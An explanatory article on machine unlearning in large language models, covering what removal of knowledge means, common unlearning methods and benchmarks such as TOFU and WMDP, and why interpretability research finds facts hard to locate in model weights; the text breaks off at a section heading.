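# Why large AI models are hard to inspect, and how far the removal of knowledge from them can be verified

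## What does it mean for a model to have lost a piece of knowledge?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen data or knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, and most of the early work to European privacy law, which lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. Much of the work now concerns foundation models, which are large models, such as language models and image generators, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Developers want to remove private details, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge from these models. Other people want evidence that the material is gone, and what would count as evidence depends on what it means for a model to have lost it.

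### Inside a language model

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or a fragment of one) with the token that follows in the text, then adjusts every weight to make the correct token slightly more probable. The weights stay fixed after training ends. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint.

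The model converts each token of a prompt into a vector, a row of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023 and which appears in many unlearning experiments, has about seven billion weights, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

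Part of each layer moves information between tokens. The rest consists of neurons, 11,008 per layer in Llama-2-7B. A neuron computes a single number from the stream, its activation, and then adds one fixed vector of its own to the stream, scaled by that number. The weights are therefore the same for every prompt, while the activations change with each one. (Researchers also use "activation" for the whole vector that a layer produces.)

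A model's weights contain nothing that looks like a record with a fact in it. A developer can delete a document from a training dataset, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that there is no comparable way to find and delete one piece of information in the weights. Training spreads the document's effect over numbers that also serve many other purposes. The effect may be stored as overlapping directions, a hypothesis known as superposition.

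### Three claims behind one word

Suppose a language model's training data included a short biography of Ilse Brandvold, an invented novelist born in Windhoek. The developer announces that it has removed her birthplace from the model.

Saying that a model has lost a piece of knowledge, such as a person's birthplace, may mean only that the model does not output it. A user who asks where the person was born gets a refusal or a different city. We call this the output claim. If it holds but someone could still recover the birthplace from the weights, the knowledge is only suppressed.

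The developer may instead mean that the model matches one that never had the biography in its training data. This is the retraining claim, and it has an exact form:

U(A(D), F) has the same distribution as A(D ∖ F).

Here D is the full training data, and F is the forget set, the part of D that the model should lose (in this case, the biography). D ∖ F is everything else, the retain set. A is the training algorithm, which takes a dataset and returns a model, so A(D) is the original model. U is the unlearning procedure, which takes the original model and the forget set and returns an edited model. Many versions of the definition also give U the retain set. The right-hand side is the clean reference model, which the developer would have obtained by training from scratch without the biography.

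The definition uses the word "distribution" because the initial weights and the order of the training examples are random, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. Each side of the definition therefore describes a distribution of possible models, and unlearning is exact when the two distributions are identical. Xu, Du and colleagues stress in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), that agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough for unlearning to be exact.

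A common relaxation allows a small mismatch. For every set R of possible models, it requires

Pr(U(A(D), F) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(D ∖ F) ∈ R) + δ,

and the same inequality with the two sides exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, if retraining lands in some set of models 20% of the time, unlearning must land there between about 17% and 23% of the time. Checking this directly takes many models, because one checkpoint is a single draw from the spread. A 2023 competition on unlearning had entrants run training and forgetting on more than 500 copies, which Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, rule out as too expensive for large language models.

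Finally, the developer may mean that no method can get "Windhoek" back out of the weights with less effort than it would take to teach it to a comparable model that never had it. This is the recovery claim, and it is the only one that describes removal in the strict sense. The comparison is necessary because fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) on the sentence "Brandvold was born in Windhoek" will produce the right answer whether or not a trace was left.

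One of these claims can easily be true when the others are false. If the developer trains the model to reply "I don't know" to every question about Brandvold, the output claim is true. The retraining claim is probably false, since a model that had never seen the biography might well guess a city. The recovery claim is also false if a little fine-tuning on other facts about her makes the model answer "Windhoek" again.

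Suppose the training data also contained a magazine interview about her childhood in Windhoek, and nobody thought to put it in the forget set. A model retrained without the biography would still answer correctly, and so would a perfectly unlearned one. The retraining claim is literally true, but the birthplace is still in the weights and the model gives it when asked. Bogen and colleagues give harder cases, in which no duplicate exists. A model may generate a deleted phone number from what it learned about phone numbers in general. A developer who retrains an image generator without copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man still has to decide what to do about photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes.

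The recovery claim can also hold when the retraining claim fails. If the developer overwrites every weight with random noise, no one can recover Windhoek from the model, but the model does not resemble a retrained one. A correct answer does not by itself refute the recovery claim, because a clean model might guess Windhoek from the settings of Brandvold's novels.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) combines two of these ideas. It defines "true forgetting" as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set, with no information from the removed data left inside. The interview shows why it is better to keep equivalence and irrecoverability separate. They coincide if the forget set covers every passage from which the birthplace could be worked out and the model matches the retrained one in its weights, since matching outputs alone don't show what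 the weights contain.

### The quarrel over "unlearning"

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers use "unlearning" for several different goals and then report whatever is easiest to measure, usually that the model fails to give a reference answer. They want to reserve the word for the retraining claim with a precisely specified forget set. They consider it useful to train a model to refuse, lower the probability of certain answers, scramble activations, replace one fact with another or filter outputs, but they think these different jobs need different names.

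They also argue that many requests never define a forget set. "Forget Stephen King" might cover his life, his plots, quotations from his books or discussion of the film adaptations, and someone has to decide which as a matter of policy. In another example, a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and must later make the model unlearn it. A model that refuses those problems would pass a test of its outputs, but it may keep the general skill it gained from them. If a model retrained without that data would lack the skill, the unlearned model should lack it too.

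Triantafillou and colleagues see the same confusion but draw nearly the opposite distinction. They use "untraining" for reversing the effect of training on specific examples, and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept that those examples illustrate. They therefore compare an unlearned model with one trained without any instance of the concept, even if the developer has only a sample of the instances. If a dataset contains many circles, removing the effect of two of them counts as successful untraining but failed unlearning, because it changes little when the model can learn the same concept from the remaining circles.

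So one paper reserves the word for the same task that the other would exclude, and the vocabulary is unlikely to settle soon. They are close on substance, since both tie a claim to an explicit reference model. For concepts, though, the reference can be hard to construct. Nobody can list every passage that taught a model weapons-relevant virology, and Triantafillou and colleagues concede that for a capability as diffuse as detecting edges in images, there may be no natural subset of the data to leave out. Yoon and colleagues answer the objection about cost by asking for a declared stand-in, such as the strongest checkpoint from before the forget set entered training. That seems right to me as a rule for reporting, but it doesn't measure how much the stand-in differs from the reference.

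### How the common methods work

Because retraining a large model costs so much, practical methods start from the finished model.

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, adjusting the weights to make the text of the biography less probable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that these adjustments do not weaken once the answer is gone, so the model soon starts producing gibberish.

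Negative preference optimisation also trains the model to make the unwanted answer less probable, but it scales each update by how probable that answer still is compared with its probability in the original model. The updates therefore shrink as the answer becomes less probable. In the analysis of the paper that proposed the method, the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than it does with unscaled updates.

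*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection under the name RMU. The method fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text pushes the activations at one layer towards a large, fixed, random vector that later layers cannot use. A second term in the training objective keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines a task vector as the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task and its weights before. Subtracting the vector from the original weights makes the model worse at that task. For example, subtracting a vector produced by fine-tuning on toxic text makes the model less toxic.

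Distillation trains a new network to reproduce the outputs of a model that already suppresses the knowledge. If that network starts from random weights and is never trained on the forget set, it should learn only what those outputs convey.

Gradient ascent is the method most directly linked to the retraining claim, since it is meant to undo a training step by reversing it. Shankar and colleagues reject that rationale, arguing that the reversed steps begin a new path through the space of possible weights instead of retracing the original one. RMU is not designed to imitate a retrained model. It makes a model produce huge random activations when processing text such as a virology paper, and there is no reason to expect a retrained model to do the same.

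### TOFU and WMDP

Two benchmarks recur throughout this literature, and they score different claims.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, resembles the Brandvold example. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, working from assigned attributes such as birthplace, birth year and genre. They fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 pairs. An unlearning method must then make the model lose what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors do not exist, the fine-tuning data are the only source of the facts. A clean reference model also takes little compute to produce, because only the fine-tuning needs repeating.

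The main score, forget quality, is based on a "truth ratio" for each question about a forgotten author. This is the average probability that the model gives to several false answers, divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true one, with an adjustment for length. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distributions of these ratios in the unlearned model and the reference model by finding the largest gap between their cumulative curves. Forget quality is the p-value of that test, and a high value means that the test detects no significant difference between the two models. A separate score, model utility, combines nine measurements on retained authors, real authors and general facts.

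A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and the strength of that evidence depends on the number of questions. With two authors and 40 questions, the test misses gaps smaller than about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, at the usual 5% threshold. With 20 authors and 400 questions, it misses gaps smaller than about 0.1. The test also compares only answer probabilities, so it can check whether the model behaves like a retrained one but doesn't examine the weights. TOFU remains in use, for instance in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), but Yoon and colleagues found that some later papers drop the reference model and count any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting.

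WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests real knowledge. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues left out the most sensitive material and asked about its precursors, neighbours and components instead. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. A good removal method brings a model's accuracy close to that level while preserving its results on general tests such as MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects.

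WMDP has no reference model trained without the hazardous material, so it tests only the claim about a model's outputs. Even a score of 25%, the level expected by chance, may not match what retraining would produce, because a model trained without the hazardous papers but with ordinary biology textbooks could plausibly score higher. Li and colleagues note that answer accuracy cannot establish full removal, because a model may hold more knowledge than its answers reveal.

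### Who wants proof, and what proof would take

The oldest demand for removal comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure, although lawyers still dispute how it applies to trained models. Bogen and colleagues argue that suppressing a model's output would probably not satisfy a law that required removing a person's data from training. Copyright holders often care most about what a model outputs, and several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. For hazardous knowledge, the recovery claim matters most, especially when a developer publishes the weights, because an attacker can then fine-tune them or alter the activations.

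Recovering a piece of knowledge once proves that it was still in the model, provided that the same treatment does not draw it from a clean model, but a failed attempt shows only that one method, with one budget, did not work. Li and colleagues attacked their unlearned models with simple classifiers trained on the activations and with an automated search for prompts, and neither recovered the knowledge. Shankar and colleagues describe a later attack on the activations that restored accuracy on the biology questions to its level before unlearning.

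Xu and colleagues build this imbalance into their definition of a pass. A model passes only if residual knowledge stays below a set threshold on every route by which it could surface, under every kind of access tested and at every time of testing. Even then, the pass covers only the routes and attacks that the testers included. For the knowledge to be absent, every possible attempt to recover it would have to fail, including those that nobody has yet tried.

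## Why can a fact not simply be looked up in the weights?

Anyone who has a model's checkpoint can read every weight in it and record every activation on any prompt. But they don't know how those numbers correspond to facts, and the way networks store and use information makes this hard to work out. If an inspector knew where a model stored Ilse Brandvold's birthplace, they could easily check a claim that it had been removed by looking there after the edit, instead of trying one attack after another.

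### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons with one clean meaning seem rare in large language models, though newer work disputes this. If one neuron responded only to Brandvold, the inspector could study the vector it adds to the residual stream. But the inspector cannot tell from an active polysemantic neuron alone what activated it, and switching it off disturbs how the model processes everything else the neuron responds to.

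The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation for why some neurons respond to several features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text concerns Namibia", and researchers often picture it as a direction in the space of activations. According to the hypothesis, a network stores more features than this space has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Each neuron corresponds to one axis of the space, so if there are more features than axes, some neurons must respond to more than one feature.

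Finding a polysemantic neuron does not prove that a network uses superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as only one possible cause of such neurons. A survey, *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), describes a proof that random starting weights can produce them even when a network has more neurons than features.

The axes of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could apply an invertible transformation, such as a rotation, to such a representation and undo it in the weights that read from it. The model would behave identically, but every coordinate would mean something different. An inspector therefore has to search among infinitely many directions.

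### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest useful example has three features in a plane, each with a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The dot product of any two is −1/2. Suppose the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, none of them negative. The network stores all three in one vector, h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃. To read feature i back, it computes the dot product wᵢ·h and replaces any negative result with zero. This last step is called rectification, and it makes the overlap tolerable:

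| Features active at strength 1 | Dot products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | After rectification |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the scheme recovers it perfectly. When two are active, it recovers each at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually inactive. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 3 inputs in 10,000.

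Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. The networks learned to store more features when each feature was absent more often. When features were rarely absent, a network stored only the two most important, each on its own axis. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

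Now suppose a developer wants to delete feature 1 from the triangle by projecting out its direction, which means removing from every vector the part that lies along w₁. Feature 1 disappears completely. But w₂ becomes

w₂ − (w₂·w₁)w₁ = (−1/2, √3/2) + (1/2, 0) = (0, √3/2),

and its squared length falls from 1 to 3/4. The same happens to w₃, so each of the other features loses a quarter of its squared length. They also now point in exactly opposite directions. If both are active at equal strength they cancel, whereas before the edit each would have come back at half strength.

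The triangle also shows why reading the strengths from h is ambiguous. Since w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0, adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves h unchanged. For example, the strengths (1/2, 0, 0) and (1, 1/2, 1/2) produce the same h. An inspector can choose between them only by assuming that few features are active at once.

### How much room there is

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. If the directions may overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with d. A standard calculation with random directions shows that at least e^(dε²/4) fit, where ε is the largest absolute dot product allowed between any two. For the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7B, that gives about 28,000 directions with ε = 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ with ε = 0.2.

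In a space with so many dimensions, deleting one direction has little effect on unrelated features. A random direction in a d-dimensional space loses on average 1/d of its squared length, which is about 0.02% in Llama-2-7B, compared with a quarter in the triangle. Related features are likely to lose more, because there is no reason to expect their directions to be random with respect to each other.

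Finding a remnant gets harder, though. Suppose 100 other features are active at strength 1, all in random directions. Together they shift the reading along the Brandvold direction by about √(100/4096), or 0.16, on a typical prompt. A remnant of strength 0.1 would be smaller than that noise, so the inspector could find it only by averaging over many prompts. They would also need to know the direction in advance.

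A network can represent features with far fewer neurons than it needs to compute them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that must compute many new features at once, for instance whether both features in each of many pairs are active. Representing m features can require only on the order of log m neurons. Adler and Shavit proved that computing them requires at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. If we ignore the constant that the theorem leaves open, the limit for a layer of 11,008 neurons, as in Llama-2-7B, is roughly ten million features.

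Adler and Shavit also gave a construction that nearly reaches this limit. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that a single layer can compute many more new features than it has neurons, and that randomly initialised networks are very likely to emulate its method. Real networks could therefore compute this way, but neither proof shows that a trained language model does. Elhage and colleagues likewise say it is very unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks.

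If the account holds for large models, it applies most to the kind of knowledge that developers want to remove, such as one novelist's birthplace, which is a very rare feature. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), rare features are the natural candidates for superposition because they seldom interfere with one another, while frequent ones may need directions that overlap less with others.

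### An answer with several sources

Even a complete list of directions would not show where a fact is stored, because a model may assemble the answer from several parts. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The model's last step converts the residual stream almost linearly into a score for each possible token, so the researchers could split the score for "Italy" into contributions from each part of the model.

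Researchers found four kinds of contribution to a model's answer when it completes "The Colosseum is in the country of". Three come from attention heads, the units that move information from one token to another. Subject heads respond to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of related words, such as "Rome" and "Italy", often regardless of the question. Relation heads respond to "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The fourth contribution comes from the neurons at the last token, which raise the scores of many countries without favouring the correct one. Most of these contributions would not produce the right answer alone, but they all raise the score of "Italy".

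Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a network that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 point if the number is even, another adds 1 point if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5, so only multiples of 6 score above zero. If someone deletes the circuit for 3, every number scores below zero and the network appears to have lost the skill, although the circuit for even numbers still works.

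In the Brandvold case, an inspector could make two mistakes. One is to conclude that a head stores Brandvold's birthplace because it raises the score of "Windhoek". The head may hold nothing about Brandvold and raise the score of every city whenever a prompt asks for a birthplace. The other is to conclude that an edit has removed the fact because "Windhoek" is no longer the top answer. The edit may have weakened only one contribution, while others still raise the score of "Windhoek".

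The mechanism also appears to run in one direction. The heads extract an attribute from a subject, so training on "Brandvold was born in Windhoek" need not create a route from Windhoek to Brandvold. Chughtai and colleagues regard their evidence for this as indirect, but if they are right, an inspector who traces the route from Brandvold to Windhoek learns little about any separate route in the other direction.

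Unlike the superposition results, these are measurements on a trained language model. The set of facts was small and hand-written, and it included only prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions. The researchers found similar mechanisms in a few other models, including GPT-J. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, so the division of roles may not hold there.

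### Layers that compensate for each other

Another way to search is ablation, which means switching off one part of the model and seeing how much worse the answer gets. A large drop would seem to show that the part is important, and a small one that it is not.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced a layer's output with its output from other prompts, then compared the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer itself contributes to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer's contribution is removed and all later layers react. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as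 large because the damage should spread.

This happened because later layers made up for the loss. In one example, after the researchers ablated the attention heads of layer 18, those of layer 20 contributed much more than before. Neurons in late layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score, so ablating a layer that directly supplied 10 points could lower the score by only 3.

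Earlier researchers had seen such backups in GPT-2 and suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause. They had no firm alternative explanation.

A small drop in score after an ablation is therefore poor evidence that the ablated part does not matter. McGrath and colleagues even suggest that a model is more likely to compensate for the loss of its more important parts. Their method cannot show whether the later layer supplies the missing information again or only restores the score. If it supplies the information, an edit that disables one source of "Windhoek" could leave a second source that contributes little until the first is gone.

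Layers also counteract each other when nothing has been switched off. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine between their contributions was about −0.2, which means that the later layer undoes about a fifth of the earlier contribution when the two are of equal length. They also found some directions in which the next layer completely cancelled the previous layer's contribution.

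The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. In OLMo 7B, whose training checkpoints are public, it was absent 5% of the way through training but visible by 21%, so the model had learned it. Patrawala and colleagues interpret the pattern as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones. Even if that interpretation is wrong, the measured cancellation limits what a reading at one layer can establish, because a trace of Windhoek in layer 12 may be gone by layer 13 and may never have influenced the answer.

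### Finding a fact and editing it

Many researchers assumed that one should find where a model stores a fact before trying to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is the classic test of that assumption. The models it used are now mostly of historical interest, the larger being GPT-J with six billion parameters, but its design has shaped much of the later work.

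Researchers have used causal tracing to locate facts. They first run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save the internal vectors. They then run it again with random noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle", which cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Finally, they copy saved vectors from a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run. The tracing effect of those layers is the share of the lost probability that this restores.

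Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly. They then edited each fact at nine different layers with ROME, a method that alters one weight matrix to make the model give a chosen false answer. The edits did not work best at the layers with large tracing effects, though they should if tracing finds the right place to intervene. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13.

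The researchers also tried erasing the true answer instead of replacing it, which is closer to unlearning. Across all task variants and four editing methods, tracing improved the explained variance by at most 3.2 percentage points. They proposed that information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what another layer holds. If so, a successful edit is not evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, or that the layer that did store it has changed.

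Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing and other methods based on the final output tend to find the parts of a model that extract an answer, and miss the earlier layers that look it up. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers on the activations and picked the layers where the sport suddenly became easy to read. Editing only the neurons in those layers gave changes that held up better when they rephrased the question as multiple choice, and when they retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. They found this in three models with seven to nine billion parameters, so some ways of locating a fact do seem to help.

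Such comparisons are weak because nobody knows where the model stored the facts. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) solved this by choosing the location themselves. They used TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, and first fine-tuned a model on the authors it was meant to retain. Then they taught it the remaining authors while changing only a random 10% of its value vectors, the fixed vectors that neurons add to the stream. Finally, they ran unlearning twice, once changing only that same 10% and once changing only a different 10%.

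Knowing the true location gave no detectable advantage. Across four unlearning methods and two models, no difference in the balance between forgetting and retention came near statistical significance. The second version of the experiment left the vectors through which the model had learned about the forgotten authors unchanged, yet the model scored just as well on forgetting. The scores depended on what the model produced, so they supported the output claim but not the recovery claim.

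In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used a similar design but also tried to restore the knowledge. They inserted the personal details of invented people into models with one and seven billion parameters. The people were split into six groups, and each group's details could update only its own random 5% of the weights, while ordinary text could update all of them. This confinement left almost no detectable trace in the weights. A classifier used to detect it scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for random guessing.

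The researchers then checked whether unlearning methods changed the right weights. They measured the probability that a random weight from the storage region shows more sign of editing than a random weight from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. The best ordinary method, a variant of negative preference optimisation, reached 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model, even though the model's outputs suggested that it had forgotten them very well. A simple method that was given the true storage location reached 0.915.

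Next they fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and asked for each deleted detail up to 200 times. For email addresses, the method that used the location leaked least. For numerical details such as phone numbers, it did no better than the best ordinary method, and in one setting another ordinary method leaked nothing.

Together, the two experiments suggest that location matters little for suppressing an answer but can matter for making the suppression hard to reverse. The evidence for the second point is uneven and comes from models in which researchers forced the facts into a known region. Ordinary training does not confine facts in this way, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memory in ordinary models may not be very localised.

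Research on naturally trained models supports the same conclusion. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identifies hundreds of vectors in two open models that appear to encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, while directly ablating them removed the associated knowledge. Comparing checkpoints from before and after unlearning therefore shows an inspector where the method changed the weights, which may not be where the fact was stored.

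### Knowledge with no clear edge

Every search so far has assumed that the inspector knows what to look for, but even a birthplace can be inferred from related facts. If a model has lost "Windhoek" but can still state that Brandvold was born in the capital of Namibia, anyone can work out the city. In *FaithUn*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) call unlearning superficial if it misses connected knowledge that should also be removed or erases irrelevant knowledge.

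The second failure is common because training on the forget set changes more than the targeted knowledge. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, attribute the collapse of general ability to methods that penalise every token in that set, including ordinary words that the model needs for all kinds of text.

Researchers had long suspected that a model's structure also contributes to the damage. If two subjects share directions, neurons or weights, which researchers call entanglement, removing one should harm the other. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this directly in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same English Wikipedia text. The forget set was the biology text, about 3.7% of the total.

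To vary how entangled biology was with other subjects, the researchers reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. During one phase of training, biology articles could change only those parts, and the model processed a tenth of the other articles without using those parts. This phase took up none of the training in one model, all of it in another, and between 20% and 80% in the rest. The longer the phase lasted, the further apart the activations for biology and for other subjects were.

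The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage at the same level of forgetting. With RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much on the retained subjects as the most entangled one. With a method that pushes the weights away from their original values, the most entangled model lost only about 1.3 times as much as the most separated ones, and the error ranges overlapped. The special phase may have altered more than entanglement, so the experiment does not isolate entanglement perfectly. However, it does rule out differences in the text or the unlearning method as the explanation, which no earlier study had done. It is unknown whether the ratios hold for models many times larger.

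Unlearning biology damaged the model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science more than its knowledge of distant subjects such as history. Wybitul and colleagues kept these nearby subjects out of both the forget set and the retain set, and used them only to measure the damage. The border between biology and its neighbours is unclear, since an article on a disease may contain biology whatever its label. An inspector who finds some knowledge of cells in an unlearned model cannot tell from the activations alone whether it is left over from the biology articles or was properly learned from the medical ones. The researchers could set a limit because they had a reference model trained without the biology articles. They stopped unlearning soon after their model became worse than the reference model at predicting biology text, and treated any further loss as damage to the model.

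## Are single neurons more readable than researchers believed?

An inspector's work would be much easier if every neuron had one clear meaning. They could write a short description of each neuron, search the descriptions for Brandvold, Namibia and Windhoek, and see what an edit had done to the matching neurons. Most researchers gave up on reading neurons this way in 2023. In the autumn of 2026, researchers reopened the question in a series of studies, and they think people can describe most neurons in current language models after all.

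### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which began the dispute, describes two discouraging results from 2023. In one, Anthropic researchers studied a small language model with a single layer and had a rater score its neurons from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The median dictionary item scored 12.

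The other result came from a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, and the researchers measured how much of the variation in each neuron's activation the explanation accounted for. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

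After that, much of the field studied learned dictionaries instead, but some results favoured neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched seven language models for individual neurons that tracked any of more than 100 features. Early layers seemed to spread many features over combinations of neurons, but middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single feature. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) then found that explaining a model's behaviour takes about as few neurons as dictionary items. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on one grammar task.

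### What counts as one job

Cammarata, who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, counted "poles" instead of whole neurons. In many current models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron can either add its fixed vector to the residual stream or subtract it. Each sign is one pole, and the two poles may have different functions. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and the team does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

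Cammarata thinks researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image-recognition model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now believes that it detected a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. He also retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

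If networks pack unrelated things together when they run out of neurons, smaller networks should be harder to read. To test this, Cammarata also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found all of them broadly readable. Neurons in the smaller versions covered coarser concepts, so one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. This is good evidence about one family of image models, but it doesn't show that language models store rare facts in the same way.

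For language models, he proposes that a neuron gains new triggers during training, each building on an earlier one, and he calls this recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated triggers.

The 90% figure depends on what the inspector counts as one job and on how weak an activation they include. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against treating the figure as precise. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. His team's tool looked only at the preceding text, so it sometimes reported unrelated jobs for that neuron when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

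*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use to judge whether a unit has a single meaning. The unit may respond to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, fit a short description, play one causal role or be hard to split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. OpenAI's 1.7% came from applying a demanding version of the short-description criterion to GPT-2, while Cammarata's 90% allows related offshoots and describes a much newer model. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't measure how much more readable neurons have become.

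A judge's willingness to name a neuron's job is also weak evidence by itself. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. (The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) A count of readable neurons is stronger evidence if the same procedure rates far fewer random directions as readable.

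### Testing the descriptions

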